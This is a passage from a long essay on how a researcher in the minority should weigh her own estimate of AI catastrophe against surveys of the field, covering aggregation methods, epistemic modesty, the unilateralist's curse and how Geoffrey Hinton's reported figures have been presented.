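| One colleague at 10% | 35% | 29% | 14% |
| Five independent colleagues at 10% | 18% | 15% | 0.003% |
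| 99 independent colleagues at 10% | 10.5% | 10.2% | practically 0% |

The 0.2 is only an illustration. If *r* were 0.1, the survey would count as about ten opinions and Ruth's linear average would be about 15%. If *r* were 0.6, the survey would count as fewer than two and her average would be 29%. Broomell and Budescu list correlations between experts of 0.60 among managers and sales staff forecasting the number of pages sold at *Time* magazine, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Ruth can't put these into the formula, which needs the correlation between the experts' *errors*. The listed figures measure how far their answers moved together, and good experts' answers should move together when the facts do. To estimate the correlation between errors, someone would have to compare many forecasts with what happened, and no such record exists for human extinction.

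The 18% also assumes that Ruth's errors are unrelated to anyone else's. If she went to the same graduate schools and conferences as her colleagues, and her errors are as closely tied to theirs as theirs are to each other, the best linear average gives all 1,490 people the same weight and she is back at 10%. Shared sources make the whole survey less reliable, but they increase Ruth's share of the weight only if she doesn't share them. To justify extra weight, she would need to point to something she did differently, such as working through the arguments before learning what anyone else had concluded. If she formed her view among friends who were all alarmed, she and her friends are also a cluster and may together count as little more than one person.

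### Agreement among language models

Kauk's study of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, provides an extreme case of agreement without independence. Kauk put the general version of the AI Impacts question, word for word, to 241 models from 33 developers, five times at each reasoning setting. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of them fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Answers from the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 varied five times as much.

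If these were 241 independent judges, their mean of 10.2% would have a margin of error of only about 0.6 percentage points. The mean would be a good measure of what language models tend to answer, but Ruth would learn almost nothing from it about the risk. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text, which include news about expert surveys, and Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect such surveys, along with choices made in training the models to behave well. The models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or the like in 18% of their explanations.

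The match with the 2024 survey median may be partly a coincidence. More than half of the models came out before AI Impacts published that figure in September 2026, so they can't have copied it. But they could have picked up 10% from the 2023 loss-of-control question, or from the many public figures who have mentioned it. Kauk also found that more expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from 7% for a typical model at the cheap end to about 13% at the expensive end. Copying one number wouldn't explain that rise. More capable models may be better at answering the question, but price is a rough guide to capability, and the expensive models may just reproduce a different mixture of human opinion.

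Ruth shouldn't count the models as 241 more colleagues, or even as one, because much of their output probably repeats the opinions of people she has already counted.

### When the minority knows something

All of these rules let a large majority outweigh one informed dissenter. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) devised a method that can favour the dissenter. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, presumably because it is a large, famous city in the state. A minority said no, probably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help, since both sides were about equally sure.

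The two groups differed in their predictions of how others would vote. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered. On average, people therefore predicted fewer "no" votes than there were. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predict.

Their explanation treats each person's answer as the toss of a biased coin. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital and 90% would if it were, and everyone knows these two figures but not whether Philadelphia is the capital. People's predictions of the share who say yes will then lie between 60% and 90%. If the actual share is 60%, fewer people said yes than predicted, and the right answer is no.

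In tests across 490 questions, the method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote, and on state capitals it made 48% fewer. Prelec and colleagues also asked dermatologists whether skin lesions were malignant and art professionals what twentieth-century works would sell for. The art results are the most suggestive for Ruth. Everyone knows that expensive works are rare, so each professional leaned towards a low price, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once per person. A typical professional recognised a $100,000 work as expensive 30% of the time, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. AI researchers may similarly all start from the knowledge that new technologies have never ended humanity, and a poll would count that knowledge once per respondent.

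To try the method on AI, someone could ask researchers whether catastrophe is more likely than not, given current evidence, and what share of their colleagues they expect to say yes. If 10% say yes and the average prediction is 4%, "yes" is the surprisingly popular answer, even though 90% say no.

But "yes" could win for a bad reason. If worried researchers keep quiet in public, as Coxon claims many do, their colleagues will underestimate how many there are, and "yes" will win because more people choose it than predicted. After a month of headlines about alarmed scientists, the average prediction might rise to 20%, and "no" would win although nobody had changed their mind about the evidence. The theory requires people to have a fair idea of how their colleagues would answer in each possible world. Prelec and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can select a wrong answer if the available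 evidence is misleading.

They could look up the truth about state capitals and skin lesions and count the errors. They present it as an advantage that their method also produces answers to questions nobody can verify. But for a single event that hasn't happened, there are no errors to count, so Ruth couldn't tell whether the method had identified an informed minority or just an unexpectedly large one. Testing the same researchers on AI forecasts that come due within a year or two would be a partial check, if skill on those carries over. Even then, the method would only produce a "yes" or "no", so she couldn't use it to settle on a figure between 10% and 60%.

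### Where the weights come from

Ruth's choice between the two averages changes her estimate by six percentage points with one colleague and three or four with five, far less than her choice of weights can. If *w* is the weight she gives her own estimate, and her colleagues are at 10%, her linear average in percent is 10 + 50*w*. It is 35% when *w* is one half, 18% when *w* is one sixth and 10.5% when *w* is one hundredth. Upco in its simplest form needs no weights, but Ruth has to choose a neutral point, and with one colleague that choice can put her estimate anywhere from 14% to 94%.

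None of the formulas supplies these inputs, so Ruth has to judge how reliable each person is on this question, how much their errors have in common and what someone with no special knowledge should expect. She can at least work backwards from an answer to the inputs it implies. If her all-things-considered view is 30%, as supposed earlier, she has given herself 40% of the weight. If the field is worth five independent opinions, she is counting her own judgement as worth more than three of them.

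## Should the researcher defer to the field?

At 30%, Ruth gives her own judgement more weight than three of the field's five independent opinions combined. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that she would need a special reason to do this. Lewis defends a strong form of modesty, in which your own conviction should count for no more than that of one other equally able person. Ruth's would then be one of six equally weighted opinions, and her linear average would be 18%.

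### The case for deferring

Lewis's main argument concerns two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They have argued about one tree until neither has anything to add, and Adam is still 80% sure it is an oak while Beatrice is only 40% sure. Oliver knows nothing about trees, but he knows how good they are at identifying them. He has no reason to side with either, so he should say 60%.

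Suppose they have the same argument about 10,000 trees. However many turn out to be oaks, Oliver will have a smaller average squared error than someone who tosses a coin to choose between Adam's and Beatrice's estimates. He may not beat whichever of them was closer to the truth, but none of the three can tell who that is. Adam and Beatrice know only as much as Oliver does about how reliable they are, so they should say 60% too.

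Ruth, unlike Oliver, has read the papers and may believe she can see where her colleagues go wrong. But her 60% estimate already reflects that reading. If she counts it as one opinion among several and then moves back towards it because of the papers, she counts the papers twice.

To trust her own view over her colleagues', the researcher needs a reason that they lack, and Lewis thinks the usual reasons fail. Showing that they have forecast AI progress badly doesn't help her unless she has forecast it better. If she shows that their careers bias them, she has to ask whether her own career biases her too. Even if only they are biased, they may still be better judges, because they may know more than she does about other things that matter.

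If Ruth disqualifies them, she should turn to the next-best group of experts before relying on her own judgment. But the other candidates don't agree with her either. The safety specialists surveyed before the Summit on Existential Security gave a median estimate of 25%, and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%.

She might instead have an argument that nobody else has seen. Lewis advises publishing it and seeing how her colleagues respond. Until then, her credence should be close to what she expects theirs to be once they have read it. If she expects their median to rise from 10% to 20%, she should be near 20% herself. If they read it and stay at 10%, the argument was probably weaker than she thought.

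Lewis admits that modest people will be wrong whenever the maverick is right, and slow to accept a new truth because they wait for others to accept it first. He thinks mavericks are wrong much more often than they are right. His impression is that even those with a reputation for beating the experts are right less than half the time, though more often than chance, but he offers no count. If he is right, such people shouldn't believe their own boldest claims. But when the subject is extinction, a claim with a one-in-five chance of being right can still be well worth hearing.

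His theory is also harder to apply when it isn't clear who the experts are. In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would probably have said that a bomb vastly more powerful than any existing one was impossible, while Manhattan Project physicists would have said it was possible. Lewis suggests checking whether one group tends to persuade the other when they talk. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration was almost exactly that test, and neither side persuaded the other.

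When experts disagree, he recommends having little confidence in any answer. About a quarter of the AI researchers in the 2024 survey put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or less, and about a quarter put it at 25% or more. Modesty therefore gives Daniel as much reason to move away from his estimate of 1% as it gives Ruth to move away from hers of 60%.

### When a field fails

The best-known reply to this kind of modesty is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is himself one of the most prominent people warning of AI catastrophe. He argues that a profession full of intelligent people can fail in ways an outsider can identify. Decision-makers may not bear the consequences of their choices, or may lack information that others have. Sometimes everyone is stuck with a bad practice because nobody gains by abandoning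 it alone. Academics, for instance, need to publish steadily in good journals, so few can spend ten years on a risky question even if they all wish somebody would.

In *Living in an Inadequate World* (2017), a chapter of the book, Yudkowsky says that he came to think he knew better than the Bank of Japan. He had sided with a group of economists who already opposed the bank's policy, rather than working out a monetary policy himself. He thinks it is far easier to pick the right side in a dispute between experts than to improve on all of them. Ruth can say something similar, since she didn't invent the case for a high estimate.

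Yudkowsky concludes that he should decide case by case whether to trust experts, and check the result whenever he can. When his girlfriend developed a headache and began to see lopsided blobs of colour, he feared brain damage and couldn't understand why the emergency room was so calm. She was having a migraine, and he thinks the nurses probably knew. But eight years after a dermatologist failed to cure his dandruff, he read that a fungus often causes it, ordered a stronger shampoo from Thailand and largely got rid of the dandruff.

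He also warns that anyone who looks for institutional failure carelessly will almost always find it, whether or not it is there. For example, it would be careless to blame avoidable deaths of babies in American hospitals on parents not really caring, when some parents drove for hours every month to fetch a drug that the hospital could not legally sell across state lines.

Ruth can test her own suspicions in the same way. If researchers play down the danger because AI companies pay them, academics should be much more worried than people in industry. In Field's small survey, academics were only slightly more worried. She has better evidence that many of her colleagues have hardly thought about the question. That is a reason to trust the field's 10% less, but it doesn't show whether the figure is too high or too low. According to AI Impacts, those who had thought a lot about the question gave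 similar or only somewhat higher estimates.

The obvious objection is that every crank has an explanation for why the establishment ignores him. Yudkowsky answers that a determined crank can misuse any rule of reasoning. Similarly, people spend about a third of their lives asleep and often believe they are awake while dreaming, but that doesn't mean you should think there is a one-in-three chance that you are asleep now. You have other evidence that you are awake, even if a dreamer would claim to have it too.

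This is a good answer to someone who thinks an argument must be bad if a crank could use it, but Ruth wants to know whether she is a crank herself. Yudkowsky's examples suggest that she could find out by checking her judgments against results, as when the headache turned out to be a migraine and the shampoo worked. She has no such result to check for a 60% chance of catastrophe, so his method is least useful for the claim where she needs it most. She can use it on smaller claims, such as whether current safety tests catch what their designers say they catch, and being right about several of those would justify giving her judgment some extra weight.

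### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose Ruth keeps her 60% anyway. She may still have a reason not to act on it alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider cases where each member of a group can do something that affects everyone. Say that 20 people each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the thing is worth doing. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 64%. In general it is

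1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>,

where *N* is the number of people and *p* is each one's chance of making the mistake.

This can happen even when nobody is selfish or unusually careless. The most enthusiastic member determines what happens, and the larger the group, the more that person is likely to have overestimated the benefits. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. Thomas Austin, a grazier, did so in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

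Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. One is for the group to share its evidence and reasoning. If that doesn't settle the matter, another is for each person to ask what the act would be worth if everyone else had decided against it. In one of their models, the true value of an act and people's errors in judging it both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two people, each should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four people, only if it is above 1.

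The remaining remedy is to "comply in action, defy in thought", which means that researchers keep their own opinion but leave the decision to an institution, a vote or their best guess at how a vote would go. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they suspended experiments on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar could agree on safety guidelines.

The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that the unilateralist's curse affects people who fail to allow for it. If Ruth has already lowered her estimate from 60% to 30% because her colleagues disagree, and acts on the 30%, she has made at least part of the correction. Lowering her estimate again because of the curse could count the same doubts twice.

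The curse fully applies to some things a frightened researcher might do. If Ruth worked at an AI company, she could secretly wreck a training run, or publish instructions for misusing a system to prove how dangerous it is. Others couldn't take the instructions back. A warning is different because people can examine it before they act on it. If they reject nine false alarms out of ten, each of the 20 researchers has a 0.5% chance of raising one that people believe, and the chance of at least one such alarm drops from 64% to about 10%.

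That assumes listeners are good at telling false alarms from real ones, but most of them can't follow the technical arguments. The press can also reintroduce the curse. A journalist who calls 20 researchers and quotes only the most alarmed will tend to print an estimate that is too high, even if the average of the 20 is right. However, the curse concerns the chance that anybody acts at all, and one more warning from Ruth hardly changes that chance because people such as Hinton and Irving have already raised the alarm in public.

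Waiting for agreement carries a similar risk. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action. If 20 researchers promised to warn the public only when all of them thought it justified, and each had an independent 5% chance of missing a real danger, they would keep silent about a real danger 64% of the time.

An imagined vote among one's colleagues isn't always the right test either. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom et al. reply that the imagined vote could include more people than those able to leak, and that successful acts of defiance may be more memorable than failed ones.

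Ruth would face the same choice about who votes, since AI researchers aren't the only people who would suffer in a catastrophe. She would also have to choose the question. A colleague who puts the risk at 10% would vote no on whether catastrophe is more likely than not, but he could easily vote yes on whether a researcher who believes it is should say so.

### What science loses when dissenters conform

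Philosophers of science have often defended stubborn researchers. *The puzzle of scientific disagreement* (Cocchiaro and Trpin, 2025) recounts Philip Kitcher's argument that a scientific community does better when its members pursue different approaches. Suppose ten scientists want to develop a vaccine and can choose between two methods. Five people are enough to give either method its best chance of success, which is 60% for one and 30% for the other. If all ten work on the better method, the chance of a vaccine is 60%. If five of them work instead on the other method, which will probably fail, the chance rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 72%, assuming the methods succeed or fail independently.

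Kevin Zollman used computer models to study a related danger, that a community will agree too soon. Suppose an old drug cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%, but nobody yet knows the new drug's cure rate. In a first trial with ten patients, the new drug has a one-in-six chance of curing four or fewer. If every doctor then gives up on it, nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake. If a few stubborn doctors try it on another 100 patients, it has only about a 2% chance of curing fewer than half of them. Their resistance to the early evidence gives everyone else time to find out that it was misleading.

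Deferring in speech can also slow a group's progress toward the right answer. A commenter on Lewis's essay describes unpublished simulations in which people guess a cow's weight in turn, and the more each person relies on earlier guesses, the longer the crowd takes to reach the correct weight.

Cocchiaro and Trpin find it puzzling that these benefits come from people who seem to be reasoning badly. If two scientists are peers, conciliationism requires each to move towards the other's view, yet science may be better off if they don't. Their main example is a dispute between Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College, and Johan Giesecke, who advised Sweden's public health agency, in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. They disagreed about how deadly the virus was and whether severe restrictions would make much difference to the number of deaths in the long run.

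Cocchiaro and Trpin argue that both men had reason to reconsider even if the early data allowed more than one reasonable reading, because at least one reading was less accurate and neither man could assume it was the other's. Ferguson also said that most epidemiologists agreed with him, but much of the research had not yet been peer reviewed, and he may have been counting the people he knew, who could well have shared his background.

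They conclude that both pressures are real and that circumstances determine which is stronger. The case for standing firm is stronger when more evidence is on its way and when the field gains from having several approaches. Urgency can favour either standing firm or deferring. They also ask scientists to be open about the values that influence them, such as caution or a dislike of government intervention.

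Lewis's neater solution is to separate what you work on from what you believe. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks he should develop his own models in the hope of moving his profession towards the truth, but should follow the consensus if someone made him dictator. Lewis concedes that this may be hard to do, because few people want to spend their careers on an idea they think is probably wrong, and the best science may require some overconfidence.

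Deferring is easier for Ruth, because a 10% chance of catastrophe is an excellent reason to study how to prevent it. A chemist who gave phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things, a 10% chance of existing might well have worked on something else. Ruth can adopt the field's estimate and keep the same research programme, and the field still benefits from her work.

This defence of stubbornness applies to what Ruth studies and argues in front of her colleagues. It is a much weaker reason for her to advise a government as though her view were correct. Cocchiaro and Trpin suggest that the COVID-19 dispute may have helped the world learn from two different public health strategies, but they also cite research that found stricter measures in Sweden would have significantly reduced the human toll.

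### Deferring without falling silent

Suppose Lewis convinces Ruth to adopt the 2024 median in full. She now believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, and she can say so if a journalist asks. That is still a warning, and about half the respondents could give it.

How much she loses by giving up her 60% depends on what she wants governments to do. Let *L* be the loss from a catastrophe, *C* the cost of a policy, and *r* the share of the risk that the policy would remove. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe without the policy, the policy is worth its cost when

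*prL* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*rL*).

Suppose a large programme of safety research would cost a thousandth of what a catastrophe would destroy, and would remove 5% of the risk. The threshold is 0.001 / 0.05, or 2%, so Ruth should support the programme at either 10% or 60%. Now suppose that halting the development of advanced AI would remove half the risk, but that going without new medicines and other benefits for a long time would do 15% as much harm as a catastrophe. The threshold is then 0.15 / 0.5, or 30%, so she should support a halt at 60% but oppose it at 10%.

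These inputs are invented, and the threshold for a halt is very sensitive to them. Someone who counts all the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent might put the loss from a halt at only 2% of the loss from a catastrophe. The threshold would then fall to 4%, and even a researcher who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% should want a halt. But if other countries carried on, so that a halt with a loss of 15% removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would be 150%, and a halt wouldn't be worthwhile even if catastrophe were certain. Two researchers can therefore agree on the probability and disagree about a halt, or the other way round. Ruth's disagreement with the median matters only for policies whose threshold lies between 10% and 60%.

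This fits the 2024 survey, in which most respondents wanted more safety research but disagreed about the pace of development. Ruth has little reason to argue over her estimate if she asks for more research, but she may have to defend it if she asks for a halt.

So far Ruth has deferred to the field in what she believes and then told others that belief. Lewis's argument about Adam and Beatrice supports only the first step. He doesn't want people to hide what they think, and says their own reading of the evidence is usually more useful to others than their deferred belief, because others can combine it with what they have heard elsewhere.

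Bostrom and colleagues' argument is about how to act. It gives Ruth a strong reason not to wreck a training run on her own authority, however likely she thinks catastrophe is, and a weaker reason to think twice before giving an interview. If she sits on a committee that licenses AI systems, Sumner's remark about the dictator also applies to her, and she might vote according to the field's estimate while continuing to argue that it is too low.

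None of these arguments supports deferring only in what one says. If Ruth believes 60% but tells the journalist to go by 10%, she has to justify that by its effect on her listeners.

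## How can a minority position be presented accurately?

Ruth might defend telling a journalist "10%" by saying the public should hear a figure that allows for everyone's opinion, not just her own. Geoffrey Hinton has publicly explained doing something similar, and others have since given contradictory reports of his numbers.

### Hinton's estimates

In a video recorded in 2024, Hinton said he put the existential threat from AI above 50%. He added that he didn't say so because other people thought it was lower, and that 10% to 20% was plausible once he took into account the opinions of everybody he knew. The higher figure sounds like his independent impression and the lower one like his all-things-considered view. But he introduced the higher figure with "I actually think", so he may have believed it all along and deferred to others only in what he said.

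Someone who hears only the lower figure learns little about what Hinton made of the evidence. Suppose he means 15%, and the people he knows average 10%. He could have reached 15% by giving one eighth of the weight to his own impression of 50% and the rest to their average, or by giving one sixteenth to an impression of 90%. Reporting only "more than 50%" leaves out his view that other people's doubts should count.

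Hinton's best-known recent figure came from an interview with the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked him if he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years above 10%. He answered that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he also said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. Derbyshire had supplied the 10% figure, and calling someone else's estimate "not unreasonable" is weaker than offering one's own. Hinton might have found 20% or 40% reasonable too.

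His first estimate, of over 50%, was for an existential threat with no deadline. His estimate of 10% two years later was for the death of every human being within ten years. One person could hold both views at once, so it would be wrong to conclude that his estimate fell.

The table lists these figures with others he has given. Currier (2024), in *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*, quotes the Guardian article that gives the December 2024 figure. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* gives the September 2026 figure, and *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives those from 2023 and October 2026.

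| When | Event | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Catastrophic consequences for humanity | Not given | About 10% |
| 2024 | Existential threat, his own view | Not given | More than 50% |
| 2024 | Existential threat, allowing for others' opinions | Not given | 10–20% |
| December 2024 | Human extinction | Three decades | 10–20% |
| September 2026, BBC | AI kills all humans | One decade | 10% "not unreasonable" |
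| September 2026, NDTV | Catastrophic harm | Not given | 10–20% |
| October 2026 | Human extinction | Coming decades | 10–20% |

Reporters have described opposite trends in Hinton's estimates. JLW Newsletter (2026) reports that he started at roughly 50% when he left Google in 2023 and later came down to 10–20%. 凤凰网 reports that he started at about 10% that year and raised the figure a year later. The newsletter seems to have mistaken his two kinds of estimate for a change of mind.

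Hinton does say that he now thinks the catastrophe could happen sooner. 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026) reports that he told the BBC he used to think of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer. A 10% chance in one decade is more alarming than a 10% chance in three. If the risk stayed at 10% in each decade, the total over thirty years would be 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, which is above the range he gave in December 2024. But if he expects most of the danger to come in the first decade, the two figures are consistent.

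Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the numbers altogether. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Hinton doesn't really dispute this. He told NDTV that his 10–20% was more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate, and TechSpot quotes him calling the same range for an AI takeover "just a wild guess". In October he said that he wasn't predicting anything and gave a number only to show that the risk was serious, since nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of rolling over.

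Huang is right that Hinton hasn't measured anything, but neither has Huang, who claims there is a 0% chance of AI destroying the world by 2030. Any figure above a few percent would serve Hinton's purpose. Ruth needs a more exact figure if she is calling for a halt to AI development, because 10% and 60% can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a halt would do more good than harm.

### Counting the same doubts twice

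Surveys would become misleading if every expert moved their estimate toward the field's median before reporting it. Suppose the five imaginary researchers' answers of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60% were their independent impressions. After reading that the field's median is 10%, each reports a figure halfway between that and their own. Their answers are then 5.5%, 7.5%, 10%, 15% and 35%, and the mean drops from about 19% to 14.6%. If they treat those answers as their own views and move halfway to the median again before the next survey, the mean drops to 12.3%, and the gap between the highest and lowest answers, originally 59 points, shrinks to about 15. The researchers now seem less worried and much closer to agreement, although none of them has learned anything about AI.

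If respondents had moved towards the mean instead, it would have stayed at 19%, but the spread would have shrunk just as much. The survey would also be slow to reflect new evidence. If an incident raised everyone's independent impression by ten points, and they all still gave half the weight to last year's median, their answers would rise by only five. The AI Impacts question doesn't specify whether respondents should give their independent impression or adjust it for other people's views, so nobody knows how much this already distorts the results.

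The same thing can happen in a single conversation. Suppose a minister has read that the median is 10% and gives Ruth's opinion 40% of the weight, as Ruth does. If she says "60%", the minister arrives at 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10, or 30%. If she says "30%" without explaining that she has already allowed for her colleagues' views, the minister allows for them again and arrives at 18%, which gives her own reading only 16% of the weight.

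In *Philosophy Without Belief*, Barnett describes a case where people should give their own answer even after they have stopped believing it. Five people on a logic team each work out whether a claim is true, then vote in turn, and the majority answer counts. Vi is right 90% of the time, and you and the other three are right 75% of the time. You think the claim is true, but Vi votes first and says it is false. If the two answers were equally likely to begin with, you should now think there is only a 25% chance that you are right. But the team will be right about 93% of the time if you all vote for your own answers, compared with 90% if you all copy Vi, so you should still vote that the claim is true.

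Barnett assumes that the players make their mistakes independently. AI researchers don't, so they would gain less. Still, a survey meant to combine opinions should ask for independent impressions, and could ask separately for all-things-considered views. The difference between the two sets of answers would show how much the researchers are relying on one another's views.

### Two numbers and one headline

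Outside a survey, whether an expert in the minority should give her own view or the majority's depends on what the listener will do with the answer. Barnett imagines fifty doctors who both treat and research an illness. Forty-five think drug X works better, while Holly and four others prefer drug Y. In past disputes like this, the larger group has been right nine times out of ten. Barnett concludes that Holly should give her patients X, though she may do more good by studying Y. She should answer X when a patient asks which drug to take, but report her preference for Y to a review panel that wants each doctor's own reading of the data.

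Some of a journalist's readers will compare Ruth's opinion with others they have heard, and they need her 60%. Others will hear from no other researcher, and her 30% would mislead them less because she has already adjusted it for the views they haven't heard. If she gives both numbers and explains the difference, each reader can use the appropriate one.

The objection to giving two estimates is that newspapers may print only one. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Hinton's personal estimate of "more than 50 percent" but leaves out his next remark, that allowing for other people's opinions would bring the figure down to 10–20%. International Business Times lists Hinton's 10% for extinction in a decade with the 10–25% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives for "civilizational catastrophe".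 It calls them "different numbers on the same claim", though these are different outcomes. A June 2024 BNN Bloomberg headline reported Hinton giving a 50-50 chance that AI "outsmarts humanity", which a hurried reader could mistake for a 50-50 chance of survival.

These examples show that careful wording often gets lost, but not that Ruth should give only one number. Hinton usually gave only his lower number, and when people found the higher one anyway, some of them took it for a retraction. Ruth can make selective quotation harder by putting both figures in a single sentence. If an editor insists on one figure for the general public, the 30% is safer, provided she calls it her estimate after allowing for her colleagues' views.

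### Defending a view without quite believing it

Ruth puts the probability of a catastrophe at 30%, so she thinks it probably won't happen. She might still want to argue publicly that it will, because the arguments seem to her to support that conclusion. Philosophers face the same difficulty whenever they defend a theory that many equally able colleagues reject.

Goldberg, in *Defending Philosophy in the Face of Systematic Disagreement*, thinks nobody can reasonably believe a claim when peers have long been divided over it and over many related questions. But a philosopher can regard the claim as defensible, which at a minimum means thinking the arguments favour it somewhat and being ready to answer objections. Other philosophers know how unsettled such questions are, so they don't expect more than that. Goldberg holds that a speaker is sincere if she has the attitude her audience is entitled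 to expect, so a philosopher can sincerely assert a theory she doesn't believe.

Barnett replies that this is still too demanding. If three theories of ethics are equally popular, someone who respects her peers can't think her own is more likely than not to be true. He proposes that philosophers hold whichever view seems right to them when they set aside who agrees with it. On his account, a person can be a sincere physicalist about the mind, with arguments she finds convincing, and still bet on the rival theory because most of her colleagues accept it. Her physicalism is close to what Ruth calls an independent impression.

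Another of Barnett's examples shows why such a view can be sincere. Basil solves a logic problem, then learns that she had taken a drug that makes people get such problems wrong half the time, so she suspends judgement. She can still defend her answer with reasons that seem good to her, but defending the opposite answer would feel like trying to trick her audience. Similarly, if Ruth told a journalist "10%" and he asked her why, she could cite the survey, but she couldn't give an argument for 10% that she found convincing.

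Suspicion, a weaker attitude than belief, might also help. Carter argues in *On Behalf of Controversial View Agnosticism* that when experts split roughly evenly on the central questions of a subject, a person shouldn't believe either side but may suspect that one is right. For example, a student who leans slightly towards B on a multiple-choice question suspects that the answer is B but isn't surprised to learn that it is C. Carter adds that someone who has to choose should act on her suspicion instead of tossing a coin.

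Carter's condition of an even split holds for one of Ruth's claims but not the other. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 51% of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, so she can suspect that the chance is at least 10%. But at least 74% put it below 60%, a split too uneven for Carter's argument to apply to her 60% estimate.

Philosophers also disagree about whether researchers have to believe what they publish. Buckwalter, in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, argues that they should believe certain claims they publish, because research as a whole benefits. Plakias argues that no such norm exists. Beebee, in *Oiling the Wheels of the Philosophy Machine*, thinks a philosopher's job is to contribute to a body of work, and that it isn't important whether she believes her contribution. Fleisher, in *Defense of Endorsement*, describes an attitude he calls endorsement, which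 a researcher can take towards a controversial claim instead of believing it. According to Plakias, Fleisher would allow publishing without belief only in some cases.

None of this makes it honest to do the same on television, and Goldberg's own theory explains why. He borrows the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that people shouldn't say things they lack adequate evidence for, and he thinks the purpose of the conversation decides what is adequate. Someone giving directions to the Empire State Building, for example, should know where it is. When a listener has to act and is relying on the speaker for information, the evidence should be good enough to make acting on it reasonable.

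People who watch the news are more like the lost tourist than like members of a seminar. If Ruth says "AI will probably end humanity", they will assume she believes it after considering everything she knows, including what her colleagues think. She doesn't, because her probability after considering all of that is 30%. Barnett mentions jurors who have to ignore a video of the crime because the police obtained it illegally. A juror can properly vote "not guilty" while being sure that the man did it. But if a neighbour asks her whether he did it, the neighbour wants an answer that takes the video into account.

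Ruth can still argue for her own reading if she makes clear that she is doing so. She can truthfully say "The arguments seem to me to point to 60%" whatever her all-things-considered view is. She can also say without qualification that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, because she would believe that whether she went by 60%, 30% or her colleagues' 10%.

### Is there a duty to dissent?

Ruth may also have an obligation to say what she is permitted to say. In a documentary quoted by the Romanian news site Știrile ProTV, in *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton says that his reputation makes him a spokesman and that he has a duty to use it.

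The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues in *The Duty to Object* that people can be obliged to speak up when they hear something they think is false, unwarranted or harmful. She compares this duty to charity. A community has to make sure that someone helps the poor, but how much each member must give, if anything, depends on their means and on what the others do. Likewise, the duty to object is stronger for people with high standing, and it changes with what others do. Casey Rebecca Johnson's collection *Voicing Dissent* (2018) examines more broadly the ethics of making disagreement public.

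The argument is easiest to accept when Ruth has information that corrects a mistake. If an official says at a hearing that no serious researcher puts the risk above 10%, and nobody else in the room knows the survey, she should say that about a quarter of the respondents put it at 25% or more. As the only expert present, she would seem to agree if she said nothing. She should also correct her allies' mistakes, such as a campaigner's claim that most AI researchers expect extinction, even though the claim helps her cause.

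The case that Ruth must volunteer her 60% estimate to the press is harder to make. Hinton and others with more standing have already warned the public, so her silence wouldn't hide the possibility. A doctoral student who could lose a job by speaking also has a weaker obligation than Hinton, who is 78 and has a Nobel Prize. Ruth can fulfil a duty to voice dissent without sounding certain, by presenting her view as a minority position and including her colleagues' doubts.

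### How institutions record dissent

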